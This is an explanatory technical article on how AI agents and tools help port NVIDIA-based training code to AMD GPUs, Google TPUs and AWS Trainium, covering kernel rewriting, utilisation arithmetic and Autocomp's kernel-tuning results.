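# Using AI to Port Training Code to Non-NVIDIA Chips

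## What ties training code to one make of chip

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which developers run on accelerators, chips built for that kind of calculation. A large model needs thousands of accelerators for weeks. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common choice. They come with CUDA, a programming platform for NVIDIA chips that consists of a language, libraries and tools. AMD sells competing GPUs, Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs Trainium chips, each with its own software.

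Most training code was developed on NVIDIA hardware. Porting it, which means adapting it to run on a different chip, used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. AI agents now do a good part of this work. These agents are language models that edit code, run tools, read the results and try again without a person involved at each step. *Neuron Agentic Development Overview* describes a set of agents from AWS that turn ordinary model code into low-level programs for its Trainium chips. How much such agents can achieve depends on which parts of a training program are tied to one chip.

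### The layers of a training program

The top level of the software is the model code, which specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and what each one computes. Researchers change this part most often. The model code calls a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, which supplies standard operations and computes the gradients (how much and in which direction each parameter should change). Large runs also need a plan for splitting the model and the data across many chips.

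A compiler then merges some of the operations and generates programs for the chip, called kernels. Each kernel runs one operation, such as attention or matrix multiplication. Engineers write the most important kernels by hand. Chips also have to exchange data, for instance to sum the gradients that each has computed on its share of the batch. An exchange among many chips is called a collective operation and needs its own library. At the bottom of the stack, a driver and runtime load the kernels and manage memory.

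PyTorch and JAX exist for all four chip families, though not equally complete on each. Below the framework almost every name changes:

| Layer | NVIDIA GPU | AMD GPU | TPU | Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | TorchInductor, XLA | TorchInductor, XLA | XLA | Neuron Compiler |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Collective operations | NCCL | RCCL | XLA collectives | Neuron collectives |
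| Driver and runtime | CUDA | ROCm | TPU runtime | Neuron runtime |

Triton and HIP both compile for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The table lists HIP only under AMD, but AMD (2026) presents it as a way to bring CUDA code to AMD chips while keeping a single source base that still runs on NVIDIA's.

The lower layers have to change because AMD and NVIDIA GPUs use different instruction sets and binary formats, as AMD explains to CUDA developers. A compiled CUDA program therefore does not run on an AMD chip. Model code is more likely to work after a move, provided it uses only the framework's standard operations.

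In practice, the hardware can affect even the design of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models, gives an unusually full account of an NVIDIA training stack. Early internal versions of Beam used attention heads 256 numbers wide. While moving to Blackwell, a newer generation of NVIDIA chips, the engineers found that FlashAttention-4, the open-source attention kernel they relied on, gave incorrect results at that width. They changed the width to 128, which more kernels supported, after experiments showed no loss of quality. Moving to another manufacturer's chips raises the same kind of problem with many more kernels at once.

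Reflection's engineers also tuned the software layers to work together. A kernel that rescales the values passing between the model's layers occupied so many of the GPU's processors that the NCCL kernels, which exchange data between chips, had to wait. Replacing it with a different NVIDIA kernel cut the time per training step by 10%. The plan for splitting the model is just as specific to the hardware. It keeps the exchanges for attention and for the model's expert layers inside one rack, where 72 GPUs share very fast links, and uses 64 of those GPUs. None of this tuning appears in the model code, and a port starts without it.

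### How each chip family is programmed

**NVIDIA GPUs.** A CUDA programmer writes what one thread does, and launching the kernel starts many threads, often millions, on different pieces of data. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, threads are grouped into blocks, and each block runs on a single streaming multiprocessor, one of the many small processors on the chip, where its threads share fast on-chip memory. Within a block, threads are divided into groups of 32 called warps, and a warp executes one instruction at a time for all its threads. If half of them take a different branch, the other half idle while that branch runs. Since the Hopper generation, four warps, or 128 threads, can issue a matrix instruction together, as MLC's *GPU Execution Model* describes. NVIDIA also has a newer programming style in which the programmer describes operations on chunks of data called tiles, and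 the compiler divides the work among threads.

**AMD GPUs.** AMD designed its kernel language, HIP, to resemble CUDA. Both use a grid of blocks and threads, and AMD's *Introduction to HIP and ROCm* (2025) matches the terms one for one: a thread block is a workgroup, and a warp is a wavefront. But a warp has 32 threads, while a wavefront on AMD's data-centre chips has 64. (AMD's graphics-oriented RDNA chips mainly use 32, according to AMD's *Hardware implementation*.) A kernel written to add up values across groups of 32 threads can therefore compile without errors and return wrong sums.

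Speed is harder to carry over than syntax, so a line-by-line translation of a kernel can compute the same results but lose its speed. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a project that supplies building blocks for AMD kernels, lists NVIDIA features that modern kernels are built around and AMD chips lack. These include matrix instructions that run in the background while the threads do other work, and a hardware unit for bulk memory copies. AMD's chips also have less shared memory per processor and consist of several smaller dies. A common NVIDIA technique assigns some warps to fetch data while others compute, but it performed poorly on the two AMD generations tested.

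**TPUs.** The main unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-and-add cells (256 by 256 on the TPU v6e) in which each cell passes its partial result to the next. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that a single scalar core issues the instructions for all the arithmetic units of a TPU core and starts the copies from main memory into a small, fast on-chip memory. Using so little control hardware for so much arithmetic is efficient, but it makes irregular, data-dependent work awkward. Programmers have no thread groups to manage. The XLA compiler arranges most of the schedule in advance, and programmers use Pallas to write their own kernels.

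On such a chip, a matrix smaller than the grid leaves cells idle, and a model sized for the older grid may need dimensions twice as large to fill the newer one. TPUs are also wired together differently from GPUs. GPUs within a fast-linked group can all reach each other directly, while a TPU connects only to its four or six nearest neighbours, in a mesh whose edges wrap around. A plan for collective operations that suits one layout can work poorly on the other.

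**Trainium.** Each Trainium core has four engines. The Tensor Engine multiplies matrices, the Vector Engine handles operations whose outputs depend on several inputs, such as sums, and the Scalar Engine applies functions element by element. The GpSimd Engine handles operations that don't fit the other three. It has eight processors that, according to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, can run arbitrary C or C++ programs. The engines run separate instruction streams in parallel, and the compiler inserts waits where one engine depends on another. A programmer using NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface, therefore thinks about which engine should run each operation, which has no close counterpart in CUDA.

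The other constraint is the shape of the on-chip memory, which has 128 partitions. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* limits a tile's partition dimension to 128, and in a matrix multiplication the dimension over which the chip sums must lie along the partitions. If that dimension has 1,024 elements, the kernel must cut it into eight pieces and accumulate the eight results in the same buffer. If the data are laid out the other way round, the kernel must transpose them first. The current generation still has 128 partitions, but AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes 8-bit and 4-bit formats that pack four numbers into each position, so that one instruction covers 512 elements.

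### Running, and running fast

A functional port gives right answers but can be much slower than a performance port, which must also run at a competitive speed. The chip's specifications do not show how large the difference will be.

In November 2025, Hu and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with NVIDIA's B200. The MI355X has a higher peak rate in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, at 2.5 petaFLOPS against 2.2 (one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second). It also has more memory, 288 gigabytes against 180, and equal memory bandwidth. Yet for the backward pass of one widely used form of attention, the kernels in AMD's own AITER library and in PyTorch reached 30% and 24% of the best speed known on the MI355X. A training program built on these kernels would count as a functional port but a poor performance port.

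Some of that gap reflects how much work people have put into each platform. The first open-source attention kernels to run at peak speed on NVIDIA's H100 came two years after the chip's release. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark that records detailed traces of training and serving runs, found cases in which one framework's best configuration ran up to three times slower than another's on identical hardware. They also warn that published wins often come from comparing a carefully tuned system with an untuned one. A claim that a port has matched NVIDIA therefore means little unless it specifies the software used on both sides.

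The usual yardstick for a whole training run is utilisation: the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model calculation. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token (a token is a short piece of text), it is approximately

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate per chip}}$$

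*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, derives the 6 by counting operations. The forward pass requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass adds four operations because it needs two matrix products of the same size, one for the gradient of the parameters and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs.

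The count leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. For a typical model, that part equals everything else once the text is eight times as long as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens at a width of 8,000. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it by adding 12 × layers × width × text length to the 6 × parameters. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the formula should count only those. Beam, for example, uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters per token.

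Suppose a dense model with 10 billion parameters trains at 500,000 tokens per second on 100 chips, each with a peak of one petaFLOPS. The useful work is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The combined peak is 10¹⁷, so utilisation is 30%, and a trillion tokens take about 23 days. If a functional port runs the same model on 100 other chips with the same peak but reaches only 10% utilisation, it still computes the right answers, but the run takes 69 days.

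Nobody gets near 100%. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA GPUs at a steady 21%, or 18% on average including the slow warm-up after each restart. A later training stage with very long texts ran at 7.7%. A port has to compete with figures like these, which came from a team tuning hard on the chips its code was written for.

Utilisation figures can mislead when used to compare chips. Each is a percentage of a peak rate, which depends on the number format. AWS lists Trainium3 at 671 teraFLOPS (thousandths of a petaFLOPS) in BF16 and 2,517 in its 8-bit format, so a BF16 run looks almost four times less efficient if measured against the 8-bit peak. A higher percentage also does not always mean more work done, because peak rates differ between chips. An MI355X at 40% and a B200 at 45% do nearly the same amount of useful arithmetic. Utilisation does avoid a flaw in the simpler "GPU busy"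 reading on monitoring screens. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this reading can stay high while the arithmetic units wait for data from memory.

### Why a lab might want a port

Research on training consists largely of experiments in which someone changes the data, the architecture or the learning method, trains a model and looks at the results. A lab has to divide its chip time between these experiments, serving customers and training the final model. The share available for experiments is its experiment compute.

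Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for some four weeks for the reinforcement-learning stage of Beam, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Beam's evaluation results kept improving as Reflection added compute, with no sign of levelling off. A lab that sees such results has a reason to give the main run as many chips as it can. Reflection's scheduler ranks all jobs in strict order and interrupts or moves lower-ranked jobs when a higher-ranked one needs the machines. In each rack of 18 nodes, the main job takes 16, and lower-priority jobs can use the other two until the main job needs them as replacements.

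If the lab's code runs only on NVIDIA chips, the way to relieve this shortage is to get more NVIDIA chips. With a port, the lab could also rent TPUs or Trainium, or buy AMD GPUs, and move its experiments there while the main run stays where it is. Whether this is worth doing depends on the price of those chips, the utilisation the port reaches, and the time people and agents spend making and checking the port. A port that runs slowly could still be worthwhile if the chips are cheap enough, or if the alternative is to wait in a queue.

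The following sections address two questions. The first is whether AI porting increases a lab's experiment compute, and by how much after costs. The second is whether it loosens CUDA lock-in, the cost of leaving NVIDIA chips that comes from the software, tools, skills and licence terms built around CUDA. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. A large lab with its own kernel engineers might gain thousands of usable chips by using agents, while a university group with nobody to judge whether a port is correct remains tied to NVIDIA.

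## Choosing a route for the port

A port starts with an inventory of the operations that the training code runs on the chip. Plain framework calls, such as a PyTorch matrix multiplication, don't specify a chip, so the framework chooses the kernel. Vendor library calls go directly to NVIDIA software, such as NCCL or the matrix multiplication library cuBLAS. Custom kernels are written in CUDA C++ or Triton, either by the lab or by the developer of a package it uses.

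*Migrating from CUDA to AMD ROCm* (AMD, 2026) sorts migrations in much the same way. Code that relies on a modern framework needs no changes, code with CUDA-specific dependencies needs small local changes, and custom kernels need converting step by step. AMD says most migrations need no code changes, but gives no count.

An engineer or an agent can do most of the inventory by searching the source. Files ending in `.cu` contain CUDA C++, and the tag `@triton.jit` marks a Triton kernel. Dependencies are easier to miss, because a package such as FlashAttention looks like any other Python import but brings compiled CUDA code with it. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* describes a scanning mode in the company's translation tool, HIPIFY, that lists each CUDA C++ file's length and potential warnings and then prints a summary.

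Two more facts about each custom kernel are worth recording: how much of a training step it takes, and whether a plain PyTorch version of the same operation exists. If one does, the port can run without the kernel at first, and the kernel only affects speed and memory use. The inventory then largely settles the route:

| In the code | AMD GPU | TPU | Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch operations | ROCm build of PyTorch | TorchTPU, or move to JAX | TorchNeuron, or move to JAX |
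| NVIDIA library calls | ROCm counterpart | Framework operation | Framework operation |
| Triton kernels | Recompile and retune | Rewrite in Pallas or Helion | Rewrite in NKI |
| CUDA C++ kernels | HIPIFY, SCALE or a rewrite | Rewrite in Pallas or Helion | Rewrite in NKI |

### Running the same PyTorch code

On AMD, this route means installing the ROCm build of PyTorch and running the existing script. The ROCm build keeps the device name "cuda", so lines that move a model to the GPU work unchanged. Packages that contain compiled CUDA code still need an AMD version.

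On TPUs the same approach used to fail often. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) ran PyTorch's own tests for 63 of its functions on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a TPU v3. The sample combined the most used functions with others drawn at random from every level of popularity. On the TPU, 44% of the functions failed at least some of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. The 20 most used functions did no better, with a failure rate of 46% on the TPU. For JAX, which Google built with the TPU's compiler in mind, only 3% of functions failed on the TPU.

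Many PyTorch failures came from operations that had not been implemented for the TPU. Number formats caused more than 30% of the failures. For example, a TPU tensor could be labeled as 64-bit while holding 32-bit numbers. Among the functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The worst case was a sorting function that took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. These timings exaggerate the slowdown for real training, because each test ran one small function briefly, and fixed overhead such as data transfer and recompilation takes up a smaller share of a long run.

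Mince and colleagues tested PyTorch 1.12, and PyTorch has since gained a new way to run on TPUs. The older one, PyTorch/XLA, collected operations and compiled them later in batches. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists its weaknesses: users had to mark in their source code which regions to compile, compilation was very slow, and there was no eager mode, in which each operation runs as soon as Python reaches it. PyTorch announced in May 2026 that TorchTPU would replace PyTorch/XLA, and Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open source that October. It makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, and the basic change to a script is replacing "cuda" with "tpu". It supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations.

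Coverage has improved quickly. In an early test, van Greunen, Basile and Ko reported in the talk *TorchTPU* (2026), the team downloaded 4,315 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 68.8% of them ran. Another 289 failed because of just 14 missing operations, and most of the other failures came from the scripts, the test system or the models themselves. By October, according to Simpson, the team had validated the 5,000 most downloaded models. This is strong evidence for common architectures but weaker evidence for research code. Mince and colleagues tested single functions precisely because popular models are a poor guide to the unusual operations that researchers try, so validating the 5,000 models does not repeat their study.

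The one-word change does not by itself make the code fast. Van Greunen and colleagues timed a training step of a small Gemma model on one TPU. It took 0.64 seconds in ordinary eager mode, 0.29 seconds when TorchTPU merged operations on the fly, and 0.047 seconds when it compiled the whole model, which was almost 14 times faster than eager mode. Changes in text length can trigger recompilation. TPUs are also poorly suited to operations whose output size depends on the data, which some mixture-of-experts code uses to route tokens.

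Trainium has a counterpart, TorchNeuron, which was in private beta when AWS (2025) announced version 2.27 of its Neuron software and has since reached public beta. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, an operation with no Trainium version runs on the host's CPU with a warning in eager mode, so the model works but may be slow. In compiled mode, an operation that the backend cannot translate stops compilation by default. TorchNeuron also runs 64-bit floating-point numbers as 32-bit ones, the same kind of substitution that broke tests on TPUs in 2023. It supports only Trainium2 and Trainium3.

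An agent is useful here mainly for the many small repairs after the first run. It can read the warnings, replace operations that fall back to the CPU, pad texts to a few fixed lengths and find what keeps the compiler from capturing the whole model. TorchNeuron can compile without a Trainium chip, so an agent can fix compilation errors before the lab rents any hardware, but it still needs the chip to check results and speed.

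### Translating CUDA source with HIPIFY

CUDA C++ files need a different tool, and on AMD the usual one is HIPIFY. It mostly renames calls, so `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`, and cuBLAS calls become hipBLAS calls. According to AMD, the hipify-clang version parses the code as a compiler would and needs the CUDA header files, while hipify-perl only matches text patterns, so it is quick but leaves more to check by hand. PyTorch's developers made a third version, hipify_torch, for their own project, and AMD's *HIPIFY documentation* describes it as useful for related projects too.

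HIPIFY cannot translate a library that has no HIP equivalent, and it does not retune code written for NVIDIA's hardware. ENCCS's training slides, *Porting Applications to HIP*, say that it also doesn't handle build scripts or inline PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language embedded in CUDA code. The slides also advise searching the code for the number 32, because a kernel may hard-code NVIDIA's warp size.

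Kitching and van Dongen raise further objections in *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms*. Programs often assemble CUDA calls from macros, which complicates translation, and some HIP functions behave slightly differently from the CUDA functions they replace. The lab may also end up with two versions of its code to maintain. Kitching and van Dongen work for Spectral Compute, which makes a rival tool, but a lab can check its own code for these specific problems. HIP code also compiles for NVIDIA GPUs, so the lab can avoid maintaining two versions. Engineers can also test the translated program on the NVIDIA machines they already have, and catch translation errors before they look for problems specific to AMD chips.

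Published figures for HIPIFY are a limited guide to porting training code. AMD found that the tool preserved up to 81% of the CUDA code in a 659-line signal-processing program. That test targeted an integrated processor, not a data-centre GPU, and a percentage of lines doesn't show how long the remaining lines took to port. In a kernel written for speed, the lines that are hard to translate are likely to be the ones that make it fast.

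An agent can help with that remainder. It can rewrite inline PTX, repair build scripts and check whether each 32 in the code refers to a warp. It can use compiler errors to do much of this work, but they don't reveal wrong warp sums, so it also needs tests that compare numerical results.

### Compiling CUDA for AMD with SCALE

Spectral Compute's SCALE leaves the CUDA source unchanged and replaces NVIDIA's compiler with one that can target AMD GPUs. The replacement accepts the same commands as NVIDIA's compiler and reproduces its quirks, such as compiling some code that a standard C++ compiler would reject. Spectral Compute has also written its own versions of the CUDA functions that programs call at runtime. For the mathematical libraries, it either writes replacements for NVIDIA's closed-source code or passes calls to AMD's equivalents.

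According to Kitching and van Dongen, SCALE covers 90% of the CUDA 13 runtime API, which most CUDA programs use to manage memory and launch kernels. It covers 70% of the lower-level driver API and 95% of the math functions available inside kernels. It also covers all of cuBLAS, cuFFT and cuRAND, and 75% of cuSOLVER and cuSPARSE.

The company tests SCALE on 23 open-source projects. Its comparison table shows SCALE running several that HIP does not, including CUTLASS (NVIDIA's building blocks for matrix multiplication), the similarity-search library Faiss, XGBoost, amgX, FLAMEGPU2, alien and gpujpeg2k. Both run others, such as Llama.cpp and the molecular simulator GROMACS. The vendor produced this table itself, and most of the projects have little to do with training large models. CUTLASS is the important exception, because many custom AI kernels build on it.

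SCALE handles inline PTX and differences in warp size, both of which HIPIFY leaves to the programmer. It translates inline PTX into the compiler's internal form and then into AMD instructions. It can fit two 32-thread warps into each 64-thread wavefront, so that code written for 32 threads still works, or use all 64 threads as one warp and warn about constants that may assume 32.

SCALE has gaps for training code. Kitching and van Dongen's coverage list omits NCCL and cuDNN (NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations), and their table of projects omits PyTorch. They list better translation of NVIDIA's matrix instructions, which perform most of the computation in a modern attention kernel, as future work. They also give no speeds for whole programs. SCALE therefore looks better suited to a separate CUDA program or a kernel that is hard to port than to a complete PyTorch training stack,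 for which a ROCm build already exists. An agent has less to translate on this route, but it still has to replace unsupported calls, act on the warnings and rewrite slow kernels.

### Moving the model from PyTorch to JAX

Neither HIPIFY nor SCALE produces code for TPUs or Trainium. JAX's 3% failure rate in Mince and colleagues' tests suggests that, before TorchTPU, a team that wanted reliable TPU support had good reason to rewrite its model in JAX. JAX code can also run on other chips whose makers supply a plugin. Google's *A Robust Open Ecosystem for All* (2024) announced such a plugin for Trainium and named AMD, Intel and NVIDIA among the hardware partners.

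Moving from PyTorch to JAX is a larger change than switching device names. A PyTorch model is an object that stores its parameters and lets the optimiser change them in place. JAX code consists of functions that take the parameters as input and return new ones, and its arrays cannot change after creation. The training loop, the optimiser, the random numbers and the code for saving and loading models all need rewriting. CUDA and Triton kernels don't carry over, though JAX can call kernels written in Pallas.

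Small differences in defaults can also change the model without causing an error. PyTorch's GELU, a function that many models apply between layers, is exact by default, while JAX's uses an approximation. PyTorch's layer normalisation adds 10⁻⁵ to avoid division by zero, while Flax, a common JAX library, adds 10⁻⁶. Flax also stores a linear layer's weights as the transpose of PyTorch's. An agent can do the conversion well if it copies the same weights into both models and compares their outputs layer by layer.

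Unless the whole team moves to JAX, someone has to keep porting every later change in the PyTorch model to JAX. TorchTPU now runs PyTorch models directly, so a lab that only wants access to TPUs has much less reason to take on this maintenance. Porting to JAX still makes sense for a team that prefers JAX's way of working or already has most of its code there.

### Having an agent rewrite the kernels

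Custom kernels remain a problem on TPUs and Trainium whichever framework the lab uses. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that TorchTPU does not use Triton, so even Triton kernels, which carry over to AMD, need rewriting for a TPU. On AMD a rewrite is optional, and is worthwhile when the translated kernel is correct but too slow.

Language models were weak at rewriting kernels until recently. *HPCTransCompile* (Lv, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that models translated highly tuned CUDA code poorly, and attributed this to a shortage of matching examples in their training data. The paper tested translation to CPU code with three open models of the time, so the result is of historical interest only. Current agents can compile and run each attempt and search for faster versions.

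For a rewrite, the agent should start from the mathematical definition of the operation, because much of the CUDA version deals with threads and warps that the new chip lacks. A plain PyTorch version can both define the operation and provide reference outputs for testing the new kernel. Connecting the finished kernel to the model takes little code. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line marker that turns a JAX or Pallas function into an operation PyTorch can call. Training also needs gradients, so a port of only the forward kernel can be used to serve a model but not to train it. For NKI kernels, AWS requires the developer to supply the backward pass separately.

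Helion, a kernel language from the PyTorch project, may reduce the number of rewrites. The programmer describes the work on tiles of data in PyTorch-like code, and the compiler produces a Pallas kernel for TPUs or a Triton kernel for GPUs. According to PyTorch, the TPU version has an automatic tuner that tries different tile sizes to find the best overlap between computing and fetching data. The same source file can then run on AMD GPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, although each chip still needs its own tuning.

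### A worked example with one custom kernel

An example language model has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 attention heads of width 64. It has about 300 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. The code is standard PyTorch except for the attention, where the researchers have replaced softmax, which normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, with their own function. They compute this attention with a CUDA C++ kernel that uses inline PTX for its matrix instructions and sums values across 32-thread warps. The kernel takes 20% of the time in each training step. The test folder contains a slow version of the same attention in plain PyTorch.

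**To AMD.** The lab installs the ROCm build and switches to the plain version of attention. If the kernel takes a share *f* of the step and its replacement is *s* times slower, the step takes

$$(1 - f) + f \times s$$

times as long as it would with an equally fast kernel on the new chip. With *f* = 0.2 and *s* = 5, that is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. A step 80% longer may be acceptable for a few small experiments.

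The plain version of attention may run out of memory before it becomes too slow to use, because it stores a score for every pair of tokens. At two bytes per score, a text of 2,048 tokens needs about 3.2 gigabytes across all heads and layers if the program keeps the scores for the backward pass. A text four times as long needs 16 times as much, over 50 gigabytes.

The lab therefore needs the kernel for longer texts. HIPIFY can convert the code that reserves memory and launches the kernel, while the agent replaces the PTX with AMD matrix instructions and corrects the warp sums. SCALE is also worth an hour's trial, because it might compile the original file unchanged. If the kernel is slow with either approach, the agent writes a new one in Triton, which the lab could also use on its NVIDIA machines.

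**To TPU.** The lab changes the device name and the setting for communication between chips, and again starts with the plain attention. TorchTPU's debugging mode, which runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish, helps locate errors. The lab then sets a fixed text length and compiles the model. None of the kernel's CUDA code is useful here, so the agent works from the formula to write forward and backward kernels in Pallas or Helion, and tests them against the plain attention.

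Basile and colleagues point out that current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently when attention heads are 128 or 256 wide, while many models use a width of 64. The lab could switch to eight heads of 128 without changing the number of parameters, but that would be a different model, and any difference from earlier NVIDIA results might come from the change in heads. Researchers who want to compare results should either keep the 64-wide heads and accept the lower speed or repeat their baseline run with the new width.

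## How an agent writes and tunes a kernel

In the example above, the lab's attention kernel needs a new Pallas or Helion version before the model can train efficiently on a TPU. An agent's first attempt may give the right answers and still be slow. To speed it up, the agent works through a loop:

1. Run the workload under a profiler, which records how long each kernel takes and how busy each part of the chip is.
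2. Pick a kernel that takes up a lot of the time.
3. Describe one change that might make it faster.
4. Write the changed code and compile it.
5. Run the new version on test inputs and compare its outputs with those of a trusted version.
6. Time it on the real chip.
7. Keep the fastest correct versions and go back to step 3.

When the kernel stops improving, the agent profiles the workload again, because a different kernel may now take the most time. Only planning and coding require a language model. Ordinary scripts can compile, test and time each kernel.

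The loop relies on trial and error because nobody can reliably predict which changes will help. Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) write in *Autocomp + Trainium Tutorial* that each standard optimisation is well understood, but it is hard to choose the right ones and apply them in the right order.

### How Autocomp searches

Autocomp, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley, starts once someone has chosen the kernel. It splits each attempt into two phases, which Hong, Bhatia and colleagues describe in *Autocomp*.

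In the planning phase, Autocomp gives a language model the current code, its measured performance, a description of the chip's instructions, rules for correctness and a menu of optimisations. The menu contains standard techniques, such as changing the tile size or fetching the next tile while the chip computes on the current one. The model picks one and explains in plain English which loops and variables it would change. In the coding phase, the model receives this plan in a second prompt and writes the new kernel. Hong and colleagues found that planning in words first helped most with complex optimisations in little-used kernel languages. The plans also leave a readable record of why the model made each change.

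A good plan can still lead to buggy code, so Autocomp requests more than one implementation of each plan. It tests and times them all, rejects any that give wrong outputs or are no faster than the version they came from, and keeps the fastest of the rest as starting points for the next round. This method is called beam search, and the versions it keeps are called the beam.

Keeping several versions lets the search follow up a change that looks minor at first. But since every version has to be faster than its parent, Autocomp cannot accept a slower kernel to reach a faster one later. Hong and colleagues accept this greedy approach because each test is resource-intensive and the number of possible kernels is enormous.

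The models kept choosing the same few options when the menu was the same every time, so Autocomp now removes each option at random before each planning prompt, usually with a probability of 70–80%. This dropout improved performance by 18% on average in the developers' tests. Autocomp also divides its requests among different language models, which tend to propose different things.

For the Trainium experiments in *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), the search kept 6 candidates, requested 6 plans for each, wrote 2 implementations of each plan and ran for 10 rounds. The number of trials for one kernel is therefore up to

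$$6 \times 6 \times 2 \times 10 = 720$$

The true number is somewhat lower because the first round has only one kernel to start from, but repairs add some trials. When a version fails its test, Autocomp sends the code and the compiler's error message back to a model and tests the repaired version too. Hong and colleagues used o4-mini and GPT-5, both 2025 models, to optimise programs of more than 300 lines in a few hours for tens of dollars each, or a few cents per trial.

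Later searches can start from earlier ones. Autocomp can save the sequence of optimisations that worked for one matrix multiplication and apply it to another of similar shape. When the search was limited to about 100 trials, this improved performance by 24%. *AccelOpt*, another system for Trainium, also combines beam search with a memory of past optimisations.

### Autocomp's results on Trainium and TPUs

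Hong and colleagues tested Autocomp on first-generation Trainium chips with two sets of kernels that AWS publishes. They averaged the speedups with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n ratios. On six tutorial kernels, Autocomp's versions were on average 1.36 times as fast as AWS's hand-optimised ones and 13.52 times as fast as the code that the Trainium compiler produced from PyTorch. The compiled code is closer to what a new port starts with.

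The second set consisted of nine kernels written by AWS's kernel engineers. Autocomp started from the optimised code and made it 1.9 times as fast on average. One kernel, a depthwise convolution (a filter that slides along each channel of the data separately), became 17.37 times as fast and accounts for much of that average. The other eight became about 1.4 times as fast on average. Hong and colleagues attribute the large gain partly to inefficiencies in the original code and partly to tuning for one particular data shape. A lab that trains with other shapes might get a much smaller speedup.

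An and Hong (2026), in *How we made attention 45% faster on AWS Trainium*, published every accepted step of one search. It started from AWS's tutorial kernel for attention:

| Change | Time after the change (ms) |
|---|---|
| Starting kernel | 0.558 |
| Exponentiate, sum and convert to 16 bits in one instruction | 0.437 |
| Load queries and keys in the same loop | 0.434 |
| Load values in that loop too, and move one transpose to the Vector Engine | 0.424 |
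| Store the attention scores in 16 bits | 0.399 |
| Rearrange the last multiplication to avoid a transpose | 0.385 |
| Change masking code that the test did not use | 0.384 |

The first change accounts for about 70% of the time saved. The original kernel exponentiated, summed and converted the scores in separate steps, and wrote intermediate results to on-chip memory. The change combined these steps into one instruction, which reduced the number of instructions the Scalar Engine executed from 1,489 to 726 and the Vector Engine's working time from 301 to 177 microseconds.

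The final change had no effect because the test never ran the code it affected. Autocomp kept it because the measured time happened to be 0.001 milliseconds lower, even though An and Hong ran each version ten times after two warm-up runs and took the slowest result. A search with hundreds of trials will pick up some noise like this. Storing the scores in 16 bits carries a different risk. It saves time by rounding more coarsely, so the lab has to decide how much rounding its tests should allow.

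AWS has since marked this tutorial as outdated, and An and Hong suspect that nobody had tuned the old kernel for the latest architecture. Part of the 1.45-fold speedup therefore came from updating old code.

Google's production kernels are harder to improve on. In *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs* (Hong, 2026), Autocomp made the FlashAttention kernel from the JAX codebase 1.41 times as fast on a TPU v6e, cutting its time from 0.371 to 0.264 milliseconds. The largest gain came from removing wasted arithmetic. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so almost half of the table of attention scores is unused. Google's kernel divided the table into 16 blocks, computed all of them and discarded the unused scores. Autocomp's version skips the six blocks that contain only unused scores, which saves 37.5% of the matrix work.

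Autocomp had less success with a second Google kernel, which handles attention when a model serves many users at once. Memory access limits that kernel's speed, so skipping arithmetic would not help much. After 15 rounds, 11 small changes had made it 1.10 times as fast.

Hong also started from plain JAX code for four workloads from the JAXBench benchmark. Autocomp translated each into Pallas before optimising it. The optimised versions ran from 1.30 times as fast as the original code compiled by XLA, for a mixture-of-experts layer, to 4.37 times as fast, for Mamba-2, an alternative to attention.

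None of the kernels in these Trainium and TPU tests is a backward pass, which a training port also needs.

### From a faster kernel to a faster training step

Suppose a kernel takes a share *p* of each training step and becomes *s* times faster. The rest of the step still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, and the kernel now takes *p*/*s*. The whole step therefore speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

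This is Amdahl's law. If the kernel takes 20% of the step and becomes twice as fast, then *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 2. The new step takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the old time, a speedup of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Even an infinitely fast kernel would give a speedup of only 1/0.8 = 1.25.

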